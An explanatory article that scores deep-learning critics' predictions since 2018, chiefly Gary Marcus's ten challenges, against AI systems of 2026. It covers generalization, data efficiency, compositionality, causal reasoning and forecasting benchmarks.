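# Deep-learning skeptics' capability predictions since 2018, scored against the AI systems of 2026

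## What the skeptics predicted and how a prediction is scored

Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. It became the leading method in artificial intelligence after 2012 and underlies today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognition. It has always had critics, including a few of its own pioneers. Since 2018 the most prominent critics have publicly made specific claims about what the method could not do, or could not do before a certain year. These claims cover everyday questions, picture puzzles, planning problems, household chores and Nobel-level discoveries, and some of the critics have bet money on them.

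By December 2026 there is enough evidence to check most of these claims, but checking them is tricky because the result depends heavily on the critic's exact wording and the kind of system the critic had in mind.

### How the systems work

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, explains it with handwritten digits. Input units hold the pixels of an image, output units stand for the ten possible digits, and one or more layers of hidden units lie between them. Each connection between units has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first answers are wrong. An algorithm called back-propagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce the error. After enough labeled images, a picture of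 a 3 tends to switch on the output for 3, although nobody has written a rule for what a 3 looks like. The image classifier that set off the boom in 2012 had 60 million adjustable numbers and learned from roughly a million pictures.

A language model is a neural network that developers train on text. They cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. Its output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To produce a sentence, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This is autoregressive generation, and in symbols the probability of a whole text is a product:

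P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

That formula doesn't require the network to work out where a sentence is going before it starts, though it doesn't rule this out either. Much of the skeptical case rests on the lack of such a requirement. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Subbarao Kambhampati, 2024) compares language models to n-gram models, an old statistical method that guesses a word from the n−1 words before it. It describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as roughly a 3001-gram model.

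Most systems of 2026 go somewhat beyond this. Reasoning models are further trained to write out long intermediate work before they answer. Whether that work should be called reasoning is disputed, and *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues against it. Many systems also call on symbolic tools such as a code interpreter or a proof checker, which makes them hybrid systems.

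The skeptics' deepest worry is about generalization. Any useful network gives correct answers on some cases it has never seen, but the skeptics question how far those cases can differ from the training examples. Marcus illustrates the problem with an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to take a number in binary, with one input unit per digit, and return the same number. All the training numbers were even. The networks then handled even numbers they had never seen, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, a network would return 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had learned to keep the last output unit off, and they kept it off for odd numbers too. Adding hidden units or layers made no difference. A person who saw the same examples would have concluded that the output always equals the input.

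Interpolation is filling in between known examples. Extrapolation is going beyond the region they cover, which critics usually call generalization outside the training data. In 1997 it was easy to see where that region ended. It is much harder with a language model trained on a large part of the web, because a test question or a close copy of it may well be in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. Kambhampati compares it to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. Interviewers may have learned something about the first candidate they asked, but now they mostly learn who has studied the question banks. To address this, he renamed the objects and actions in standard planning problems without changing the logic. GPT-4's accuracy collapsed, while conventional planning programs had no trouble. Another remedy is to write new problems and keep them secret.

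### The critics and their doubts

Marcus, long at New York University and the founder of a machine-learning startup that Uber bought, doubts that neural networks can generalize reliably without symbolic methods, the explicit rules and variables used in older AI and ordinary programming. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university and his frequent co-author, doubts that neural networks have the common sense people use in everyday situations. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and a founder of the company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, doubts that capable robots and driverless cars will arrive as soon as others promise. François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, doubts that current models can handle problems unlike those they were trained on. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, doubts that a system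 can learn meaning from the form of text alone. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), doubts that language models are a route to human-level intelligence. Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University and a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubts that language models plan or reason at all, rather than retrieve something close to an answer.

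Hardly any of the skeptics want to abandon deep learning. Marcus called it "one tool among many" in his 2018 paper, and Kambhampati proposes using language models as sources of ideas. The skeptics also disagree with one another. Marcus thanked Chollet and Davis for comments on the paper, but LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, was among its harshest critics. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called it a "disappointing article" and objected that deep networks learn internal representations as well as mappings from inputs to outputs. LeCun agreed and said the number of valuable recommendations in Marcus's work was "exactly zero". Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports the exchange.

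In July 2026 LeCun told a conference in Paris that language models are useful but would not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He had left Meta and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds "world models", systems meant to understand the physical world somewhat as a child does. Marcus was still arguing for symbolic methods instead in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026). Kambhampati thinks a video-only approach to world models is the wrong bet, according to the episode notes for Audible's *Reasoning Models and Planning*. Because these critics disagree about what would work, a result that counts against one critic's view may have no bearing on another's, or may even support it.

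### The forms a prediction takes

Skeptics often make a prediction by citing a question that a system got wrong, which they take as a sign of a deeper problem. Davis and Marcus asked in 2015 whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. A correct answer to that question now proves little, since it has been public for eleven years. A run of correct answers to new questions of the same kind would count against the claim. Likewise, one silly answer is weak evidence of a general incapacity, and a systematic failure is much stronger evidence. Robin Jia and Percy Liang, whose experiment Marcus cites, found a systematic failure when they added a misleading sentence to reading-comprehension passages. Mean accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

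Each item in a list of challenges, such as the ten in Marcus's 2018 paper, needs a separate answer. Nine of his ten headings contain the phrase "thus far", so a system of 2026 cannot show that they were false when he wrote them. It can still overturn the expectation behind them, that deep learning would have to be combined with other techniques to overcome these problems.

A critic who makes a prediction with a test set publishes the problems and the scoring rules, and a high enough score under those rules disproves the prediction that machines will do badly. Chollet has written of ARC-AGI-1, his first set of visual puzzles, that failure "signifies a near-total inability to adapt", in a remark collected by the programmer Simon Willison. He reads less into success. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, puts the player into simple video games without instructions. In Fast Company Middle East's *A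 top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that even solving it properly, without brute force or training on millions of games, would not mean a system was at human level. A high score therefore does not by itself count against his broader view of intelligence.

In a theoretical argument, a skeptic reasons from how a system works to the conclusion that it cannot do something. Kambhampati, for example, argues roughly that a language model reconstructs likely continuations word by word, that this amounts to approximate retrieval, and that retrieval is not planning. One clear counterexample refutes the conclusion, even if no one can find the faulty step. But the counterexample has to be a system of the kind the argument describes. If it has other machinery attached, the argument may still hold, but more narrowly.

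Dated forecasts are easier to score, at least in principle. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* explains the labels Brooks has used since 2018. A "NET 2028" (no earlier than 2028) forecast fails if the event happens before 2028. A "BY 2031" forecast fails if 2031 ends without the event. "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050. Brooks grades himself in public every January, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), and in the summer of 2026 he also declared the outcomes of several forecasts before their dates. His grading shows that the meaning of a forecast can change even when its date does not. He had predicted that driverless taxis, meaning taxis with no human involved, would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He now also counts services in which a remote operator can step in, which makes the event more likely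 to happen and his forecast easier to refute. Elsewhere he claims accuracy because what companies delivered is not what they had promised, and that works in his favor. The fair approach is to score the original wording first and then mention the revision.

On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI systems will be able to perform at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage pays $20,000 to charity if they cannot, and Marcus pays $2,000 if they can. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task does not fail merely because nobody tried it. Marcus would win even if AI systems could do seven of the ten tasks he listed, which is a good reason to score the tasks one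 by one.

### Met, narrowed and standing

A challenge is met when a 2026 system does the task as reliably as the challenge requires. It is narrowed when systems do part of the task, or do it with help or less reliably, so that only a weaker form of the critic's claim still holds. It is standing when no public evidence shows a system doing the task. Rumors about unreleased models do not change a verdict, but published results from them can. For a dated forecast, we also record whether the event came before or after the year the critic named, since a critic can be right that something would not happen by 2025 even if it happens in 2026.

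All of this applies to the challenge as worded, and even small words can change the score. As a hypothetical example, suppose the only published result on the subject uses a set-up that Kambhampati's group recommends in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A language model drafts plans for 100 problems about rearranging stacks of blocks. A separate program checks each plan and returns any errors, and the model tries again. At the end, 90 of the 100 problems have a valid plan.

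If a critic wrote that no system built on a language model *can* solve such problems, the challenge is met. If the critic wrote that no such system can solve them *reliably*, it is narrowed, because the system still fails on one problem in ten. If the critic wrote that a language model cannot solve them *without other tools*, it is standing, because the experiment did not test the model alone. Critics often wrote only that "language models cannot plan" and did not mention tools. In that case, success with a checker narrows the claim to one about unaided models.

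There is a measurable gap between what AI systems can do and what they do reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, gave 18 models several tries at each of 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four. Almost every question proved solvable, but the models were often inconsistent when a question was repeated or its surface details changed slightly. The trouble was concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra thinking time helped only a little. The claim that models cannot answer such questions is therefore wrong, though there is still a case that they cannot answer them reliably. Few critics say how much reliability they want, but Davis defines success on the proof-translation task in the Marcus–Brundage bet as 20 papers out of 20.

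Even a carefully worded prediction can be hard to score. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes the writer's own prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A few months later the writer decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but on closer inspection found the matter more ambiguous.

Claims that no observation would count against receive no verdict. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), Marcus graded an essay he had published in 2022. Two of its claims were that not a single radiologist had lost a job to deep learning and that machines were a long way from being able to "genuinely understand human language". He marked both "still true". Anyone can check the first, but he gave no test for the second, and it is hard to think of a performance that he would have to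 accept as genuine understanding. LeCun's "real intelligence" and Brooks's robot with "any real idea about its own existence" have the same problem. These claims may be correct, but they can be scored only when the critic attaches a task to them, as Kambhampati did when he renamed the blocks.

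## 2018: Marcus's challenges on learning and generalization

In "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal", released in January 2018, Marcus listed ten challenges for deep learning and illustrated most of them with an example that anyone could later try on a machine. In his view, deep learning:

1. is data hungry
2. is shallow and transfers poorly to new situations
3. has no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure
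4. struggles with open-ended inference
5. is not transparent enough
6. is poorly integrated with prior knowledge
7. cannot inherently tell causation from correlation
8. presumes a largely stable world
9. gives good approximations that often cannot be fully trusted
10. is difficult to engineer with

All of Marcus's headings except the eighth include the qualifier "thus far". Tsimenidis's *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) discussed many of the same limits and concluded that they were not shrinking.

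Challenges 1 to 4 and 6 concern what a system can learn and how widely it can apply what it learns. Marcus thought most of them came from poor generalization outside the training data, which he called "this fundamental problem". His clearest illustration was the 1997 experiment in which networks trained to copy even numbers output 14 when given 15.

### Why the copying network answers 14

The task uses the numbers from 0 to 31, each written as five binary digits, with one input unit and one output unit per digit. In this notation 15 is 01111 and 14 is 01110. Marcus's networks had a hidden layer, but a network without one fails in the same way and is easier to follow. Each of its outputs is a weighted sum of the inputs:

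yᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢ₅x₅

After each example, training changes every weight in proportion to the error at the output and the value of the input. If tᵢ is the correct output and η is a small step size, the change is:

Δwᵢⱼ = −η (yᵢ − tᵢ) xⱼ

Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so x₅ is 0 in every training example, and training leaves the weights attached to it at their small, arbitrary starting values. The correct value of the last output is also always 0, so training pushes the other weights leading into that output toward 0.

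Then the network gets 15, and the last input switches on for the first time. Training has never changed the weight from this input to the last output, and the other weights into that output are close to 0, so the output stays off and the answer is 14. The first four outputs have learned to copy their digits, but each output has its own weights, so this learning doesn't transfer to the fifth. Adding a hidden layer doesn't help, because training doesn't change the weights from the last input to the hidden units either.

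Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues reproduced the failure in *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018). Their simple network had a squared error of about 0.000008 on even numbers and 0.99 on odd ones, roughly what one completely wrong digit would produce. They then found four changes that brought the error on odd numbers below 0.0001. The first, which they called a cheap hack, swapped the numerical codes for 0 and 1 so that the last input was always on during training. The second required the weights to preserve everything in the input, and the third converted the five digits to a single number before training. The fourth and most instructive was convolution, which slides one small set of weights across all the positions, so that whatever the network learns about copying one digit applies to the rest.

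Neural networks could do the copying task within months of Marcus's paper, so that challenge is met. Marcus had already granted that convolution would solve problems of this kind, but he objected that it was not a general solution. Later work on small networks mostly supports that objection. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) reports that larger hidden layers had no effect on a similar problem, while adding units that compare inputs directly made generalization almost perfect. In *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020), success depended on how the inputs were encoded.

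The network was not obviously wrong. "Copy the number" and "copy the first four digits and write 0" fit the even numbers equally well. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that people find the task easy because copying stands out to them, and that other tasks lack such an obvious rule. Any learner needs some assumption to generalize from even numbers to odd ones. In all of these repairs, a person who already knew the answer supplied it. Marcus's broader claim, that deep learning has no general way to generalize outside its training data, has not been refuted.

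### Learning a word and learning a language

Marcus illustrated deep learning's need for large amounts of data with the invented word "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 but under 21. Someone who hears that definition once can work out whether a friend has a schmister, and that the friend's parents probably don't. Marcus wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning abstractions from verbal definitions and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

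Deep learning has since acquired a mechanism for learning words from their definitions. A language model can pick up a definition or a pattern from its prompt, the text it reads before answering, and use it straight away. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as in-context learning. The model's weights do not change, but its predictions do, because the text they depend on now includes the definition. Training, by contrast, alters the weights and has a lasting effect. A chatbot can use "schmister" correctly for a whole conversation but not in the next, unless someone supplies the definition again.

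Experiments have tested this ability with other words. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), language models read a definition and had to name the thing it described. Given only one demonstration, the model tended to copy it, but with a few more it reliably found the right word. It did worse when the researchers scrambled the definition's word order, which suggests it used more than the individual words. The concepts were familiar, so the models only had to recognize them. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) tested a harder task, defining a word after seeing it in a single example sentence. An ordinary baseline model often did badly, and one of its answers was "a wug is a wug". A model specially trained for the task produced reasonable definitions.

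An explicit definition is easier to use than an example sentence, and the chatbots of 2026 meet this part of the challenge by handling the schmister case without special practice.

Leading models, however, train on far more language than people encounter growing up. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, or from 50,000 to around a million times as much. Such estimates are rough. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* puts a typical training set at 1,000 times the words a 13-year-old has encountered, which implies that children encounter much more language and models train on less than Patel estimates.

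Some researchers think the comparison is unfair because evolution has already done much of the training for people. Patel answers that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store the weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. Another objection is that children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, but Patel points out that people born blind or deaf still develop general intelligence with much less of that input. He also considers whether larger models would close the gap. By a standard formula relating a model's performance to its size and its data, even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed only about tenfold.

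The objection is stronger for particular skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes this as fine-tuning on top of years of earlier learning. Patel counts those years too and still finds the teenager at least a thousand times more efficient than driverless-car software. Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist whose team trained a model to learn words from recordings of one child's experience, told Scientific American that current models get more input than they need. If he is right, some of the gap comes from how companies choose to train their models rather than from what the method requires.

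The best way to test this is to limit the training data. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest whose standard tracks allow at most 100 million or 10 million words. Outside the contest, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained language models on 100 million tokens, about half of Patel's figure for a human upbringing. They went through the same text hundreds of times, saved many versions of the model, trained each new version partly on the previous one's predictions, and combined the results. By their measure of prediction error, this used data about 12.9 times as efficiently as a standard baseline. A simpler group of eight models had already reached about 10 times the baseline's efficiency, so most of the gain came from repetition and averaging.

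That is a large improvement, but the resulting system was still weak. It scored about 68% on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical knowledge where guessing would score 50%. Even if a 12.9-fold gain carried over to the largest models, the low end of Patel's gap would still be nearly 4,000-fold. The gains reported so far at larger scale are smaller. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a design change that let a model with 8 billion parameters reach the same score on a general-knowledge test with about 30% fewer tokens.

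Video games are the exception. Marcus had cited DeepMind's Atari players as systems that needed vast experience, but this is no longer much of an objection on the 26 Atari games in a common test. The test allows a program about two hours of play on each game and scores it so that 0 is random play and 1 is the human average. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports a score of 0.96 from training five networks together and averaging their estimates. It also reports that an earlier system had already passed the human level with more intensive training on the same two hours. The test leaves out games that demand much exploration or memory, and its score ignores the best and worst quarters of the results.

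Overall, the data-hunger challenge has narrowed. Networks can learn a word from one definition and can learn many Atari games in an afternoon, but no public system has learned a language to an adult's level from only as much language as an adult has encountered.

### Games with small changes

Marcus used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, to argue that learning a game quickly doesn't mean learning much about it. A popular video credited DeepMind's system with realizing that the best strategy was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus replied that the system didn't understand what a tunnel or a wall was. Researchers at the company Vicarious had found that A3C, a more efficient successor, failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or added a wall in the middle of the screen.

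Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a broader version of this test in which most of the changes made the games easier. They altered the games by changing values in memory during play. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, they made the opponent stand still after returning the ball. The Pong change exposed a shortcut the agents had learned. They judged the ball's height partly from the opponent's paddle, which normally moves up and down with the ball, so they lost track of the ball when the paddle stopped moving.

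The agents had trained on 200 million frames per game, which is more than five weeks of continuous play. The best of them, IMPALA, lost over half its score on 10 of 15 altered games, and the other deep-learning agents did worse. Around 130 people recruited online each practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and altered versions for 15 minutes each. Their average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist, and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

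The comparison slightly favors the people, because they played the altered version last and had more practice by then. IMPALA also started from such high scores that it stayed above human level on average across a wider set of changes. Neither point explains why an agent would get worse at crossing a road when the traffic stops. Performance fell less for some agents that worked with a list of objects instead of raw pixels, as Marcus would have expected, but they too had trouble when the rules changed. His Breakout challenge still stands for agents trained on a single game.

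Marcus's other example of shallow learning came from a reading experiment in which Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to passages. One passage was about the quarterback John Elway and a Super Bowl. When they added a made-up sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had played in a "Champ Bowl", models that had correctly picked out Elway gave wrong answers. Those models were trained on one kind of question with one set of passages, while today's language models are trained much more broadly. The weakness hasn't vanished, though. Models still answer slightly altered questions unevenly in Google's benchmark, and *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) also points to sharp drops in performance when researchers alter the wording or numbers in mathematical problems. For language, the transfer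 challenge has narrowed to whether models answer consistently when a question is slightly changed.

### Recombining commands

In his third challenge, Marcus argued that networks treated sentences as flat strings of words and relied on clues such as position, even though sentences have smaller structures nested inside larger ones. In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", for example, the teenager set the record, although "the Atlantic" is closer to "set".

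His main evidence was a 2017 experiment by Lake and Marco Baroni. They trained networks to turn commands into actions, so that "walk twice" became WALK WALK, and then tested them on new combinations. A person who knows "walk twice" and learns "jump" can follow the command "jump twice". The networks did well when the new commands were close to the training examples, but failed "spectacularly", in the researchers' words, when they had to recombine the parts systematically.

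Six years later, the same two researchers largely reversed that result. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) kept a standard kind of network but changed its training. They gave it 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own invented language. In one language, "dax" means red, "lug" means blue, and "kiki" swaps the words on either side, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. The network saw 14 worked examples and had to interpret new phrases. Because every puzzle had different rules, memorizing one language didn't help, and the network had to get better at working out new languages from examples, which is again in-context learning.

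On the old test with "jump", a network with ordinary training got 99.27% of the commands wrong, and one with the new training got 0.22% wrong. In a test on an invented language, 25 people gave the strictly correct answer 80.7% of the time, and the network with the new training did so 82.4% of the time. These figures are close partly because the researchers had mixed human-like mistakes into the training. When the best version of the network gave its most likely answer each time, it got everything right. The network still failed completely on commands that required longer action sequences than any in its training. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar gain on a different task, in which networks trained on many related problems could handle combinations of colors and animals missing from their examples.

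Willkomm and colleagues re-examined the 2023 method. Their copy of the network scored 95.2% on the original kind of test, but most of those questions were short and closely resembled the training puzzles. They then gave the network two rules, one that reversed its inputs and one that kept them in order, and tested whether it could alternate between them. It could do each step separately, but in one arrangement it never got the whole problem right, even though it answered both parts correctly 98.8% of the time. Most of its wrong answers matched the result of applying the reversing rule at every step.

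Another of their tests resembles Marcus's experiment with even numbers. In training, every basic word had stood for exactly one color. The researchers then used a word that stood for two colors and showed it only inside longer phrases. The network reproduced all those phrases correctly, but when given the word by itself, it always produced one color. The network had also never produced more than eight symbols in training, and it almost always stopped after eight when the correct answer was longer.

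The last two failures are no surprise, because Lake and Baroni had warned that the method would not extend to kinds of puzzle missing from training. The failure on alternating rules is harder to excuse, because both rules and the lengths involved were familiar. However, nobody knows how well people would do on that test. The original network also had only about 1.4 million parameters, so its failures don't show that the largest language models would fail too. Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests of GPT-4 did not settle that question.

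How much this matters depends on what the critics were asking for. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who began this argument in 1988, objected that nothing about networks guaranteed they would combine ideas systematically, though they did not deny that some network might. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out that a training method that reliably produced such networks would therefore count against their argument, but one successful network would not. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that the 2023 method offers no such guarantee and that its networks do not even behave systematically. Marcus's phrase "no natural way" is closer to a complaint about guarantees than about scores. His challenge is narrowed, because the spectacular failures he cited have gone but less obvious ones remain.

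### Inference and prior knowledge

The fourth challenge was inferring what a text does not state. Marcus contrasted "John promised Mary to leave" with "John promised to leave Mary". A reader who misses the difference cannot say who is leaving whom, or guess what might happen next. The systems of 2018 could often find an answer stated in a passage, but they were much worse at combining several sentences or adding background knowledge. Marcus wrote that none of them could draw open-ended inferences from knowledge of the world with anything like human accuracy.

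The chatbots of 2026 can tell Marcus's two sentences apart and explain what follows from each. Those sentences have long been public, so Google's benchmark of easy questions is better evidence. The models were capable but inconsistent on that benchmark. They have made progress on Marcus's challenge but have not met it, because he asked for human-level accuracy.

The remaining challenge, on prior knowledge, has held up worst. Marcus complained that researchers preferred to have networks learn everything from scratch. One group, for example, had trained a system to predict how towers of blocks would fall without giving it any physics beyond what was implicit in the network's design. He doubted that such systems could absorb a general statement like "all men are mortal", and he used three questions from his work with Davis to show what was missing. Besides the one about the pin and the carrot,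 he asked whether Prince William is taller than his baby son and whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.

As far as Marcus knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning, and he took them as a sign that "entirely different sorts of tools" were needed. Language models now answer them, so the challenge is met for simple everyday questions in words. The models got most of the relevant knowledge from training on large amounts of data, the method he thought unsuitable. The visual lapses in Google's benchmark are not failures on this kind of question.

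Marcus also asked how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and whether to major in math or neuroscience. "No training set will tell us that," he wrote. Chatbots now give advice on both. The bicycle advice is easy to check, but the question about the major has no agreed answer, so it gets no verdict.

The more technical half of Marcus's complaint, that there was no straightforward way to put known facts and laws into a network, now applies less broadly, because anyone can type Newton's laws or a repair manual into a prompt and a model can work from them. But a model given a rule may not apply it in every case. The small networks that Willkomm and colleagues tested sometimes failed to apply a rule even when they had reproduced every example of it correctly.

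## 2018: Marcus's challenges on causation, change and trust

The other half of Marcus's list is about whether people can rely on what a network has learned. He argued that deep learning doesn't distinguish causation from correlation and depends on a stable world, and that its models are hard to interpret, easy to fool and hard to build on.

### Causation

Marcus's example was children's height and vocabulary. Taller children know more words, but only because they tend to be older. A network easily learns the correlation, he wrote, but it has no inherent way to represent that growing taller doesn't cause a child to learn words.

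The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a related argument in the same month. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorted questions into three levels:

1. **Association:** what does seeing one thing tell us about another? A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss.
2. **Intervention:** what happens if we change something? A shop might ask what doubling the price would do to sales.
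3. **Counterfactual:** what would have happened in this case if something had been different?

Marcus's example shows how the first two levels come apart. Suppose half the children in a group are 5 and half are 10. Among the 5-year-olds, 10% are tall and 10% have a large vocabulary. Among the 10-year-olds, both figures are 90%. Within each age, height and vocabulary are unrelated. The chance that a tall child has a large vocabulary is then:

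P(large vocabulary | tall) = (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.82

Now suppose a drug makes every child tall. Pearl writes such an intervention with the word "do":

P(large vocabulary | do(tall)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

The drug doesn't change vocabulary, since half the children had a large vocabulary to begin with. But a table of only heights and vocabularies could look the same in a world where being taller did increase vocabulary. To get from 0.82 to 0.5, we need to know about age and its effects. We need to know still more to tell whether a particular tall child would know fewer words if she were short. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that each step up requires stronger assumptions or better data.

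Pearl put neural networks on the first level. *Measuring Causality* (2019) reports his view, from *The Book of Why*, that machine learning still worked purely by association. His argument is strongest for a network trained only on passively collected data. Language models are also trained on textbooks that state what causes what, and when they work as agents they can run experiments.

Chatbots can explain the height example, but that proves little about whether they understand causation, because the explanation is in their training text. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of What If* that it is still unclear whether good results on causal tests come from understanding or from associations learned in training. For a fair test, the questions must be about a system whose workings no one has written about.

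In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) built such systems. Each is a simulated greenhouse, hospital ward, data center or similar operation whose output has fallen. The names and measurement units are realistic, but a random draw decides which of about 25 controls matter, so general knowledge is little help. The model gets 15 experiments. In each, it can either record 400 units as they are or set the controls and observe the effect on 400 new ones. It must then recommend a repair and explain the cause. A repair passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known repair.

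GPT-6 Astra did best of the 12 models, giving both a good repair and a good explanation for 43% of the 54 test systems. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights scored below 4%. If we count only the repair, Astra succeeded a little over half the time. In one group of systems, the right repair was the opposite of what the correlation in the records suggested. Astra repaired 56% of those, but only 6% of the systems with two independent causes.

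The strongest models usually tested the right controls but missed the right dose or combination. When a model tried a repair that worked, it almost always recommended that repair. The models were therefore weaker at choosing experiments than at interpreting their results. A companion test by the same team supports this. Its questions named the cause and effect to investigate, and several models got 96% to 100% right. On harder tasks, such as finding a treatment that helps most patients without harming a protected group, the best score was 94%.

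There is less evidence on the third level. Wang and colleagues collected 220 open questions, many from online forums, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, with 64.6 out of 100. The answers often skipped steps or reverted to what happened in the real world. But these questions have no single right answer, and the grader was GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model. Half the score measured whether an answer stated the causal links attributed to it, not whether those links are true. The models tested are also no longer the strongest.

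Pearl's claim no longer holds for language models that can experiment, since they answer second-level questions about unfamiliar systems. His mathematical point that passive data alone cannot settle such questions still holds. Marcus's challenge now applies more narrowly, because models can tell causes from correlations but are unreliable when they have to work out for themselves what to test.

### A changing world

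Marcus expected deep learning to do well in settings with fixed rules, such as the board game Go, and less well in politics and economics. He warned that systems for predicting stocks might eventually fail, as Google Flu Trends did. It tracked flu through web searches and did well until it missed the peak of the 2013 season.

Language models have an obvious form of this problem, because their weights contain nothing about what happened after their training stopped. Forecasting contests test whether they can still predict later events. Since the answers don't exist yet, the training data can't contain them.

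The Metaculus Cup is one such contest, open to people and machines on the forecasting site Metaculus. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer edition, and AI held five of the top ten places. When it ended in September, AI systems had taken first and second place, the first time any AI had won. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) withdrew his claim of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He also compared such tournaments to exhibition matches and warned against concluding that AI had become the equal of human forecasters, although he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

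A more controlled comparison pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots, on the same questions and with the professionals' answers hidden. One question from spring 2026 was how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question for every season, where zero would mean a tie:

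| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals have won every season, but the last two average margins are well within the range of chance. In spring, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were larger. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. On a separate test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI probably now matches people with exceptional forecasting records.

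In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested how much of this comes from search, using 144 questions from betting markets in September 2026. They saved the pages that four search services returned while each question was still open, then later gave them to models. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

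Without search, every model did worse than that, scoring 0.258 to 0.300. With search, the models scored 0.208 to 0.244, while the market price scored 0.176. Switching search services changed one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst of the four main models.

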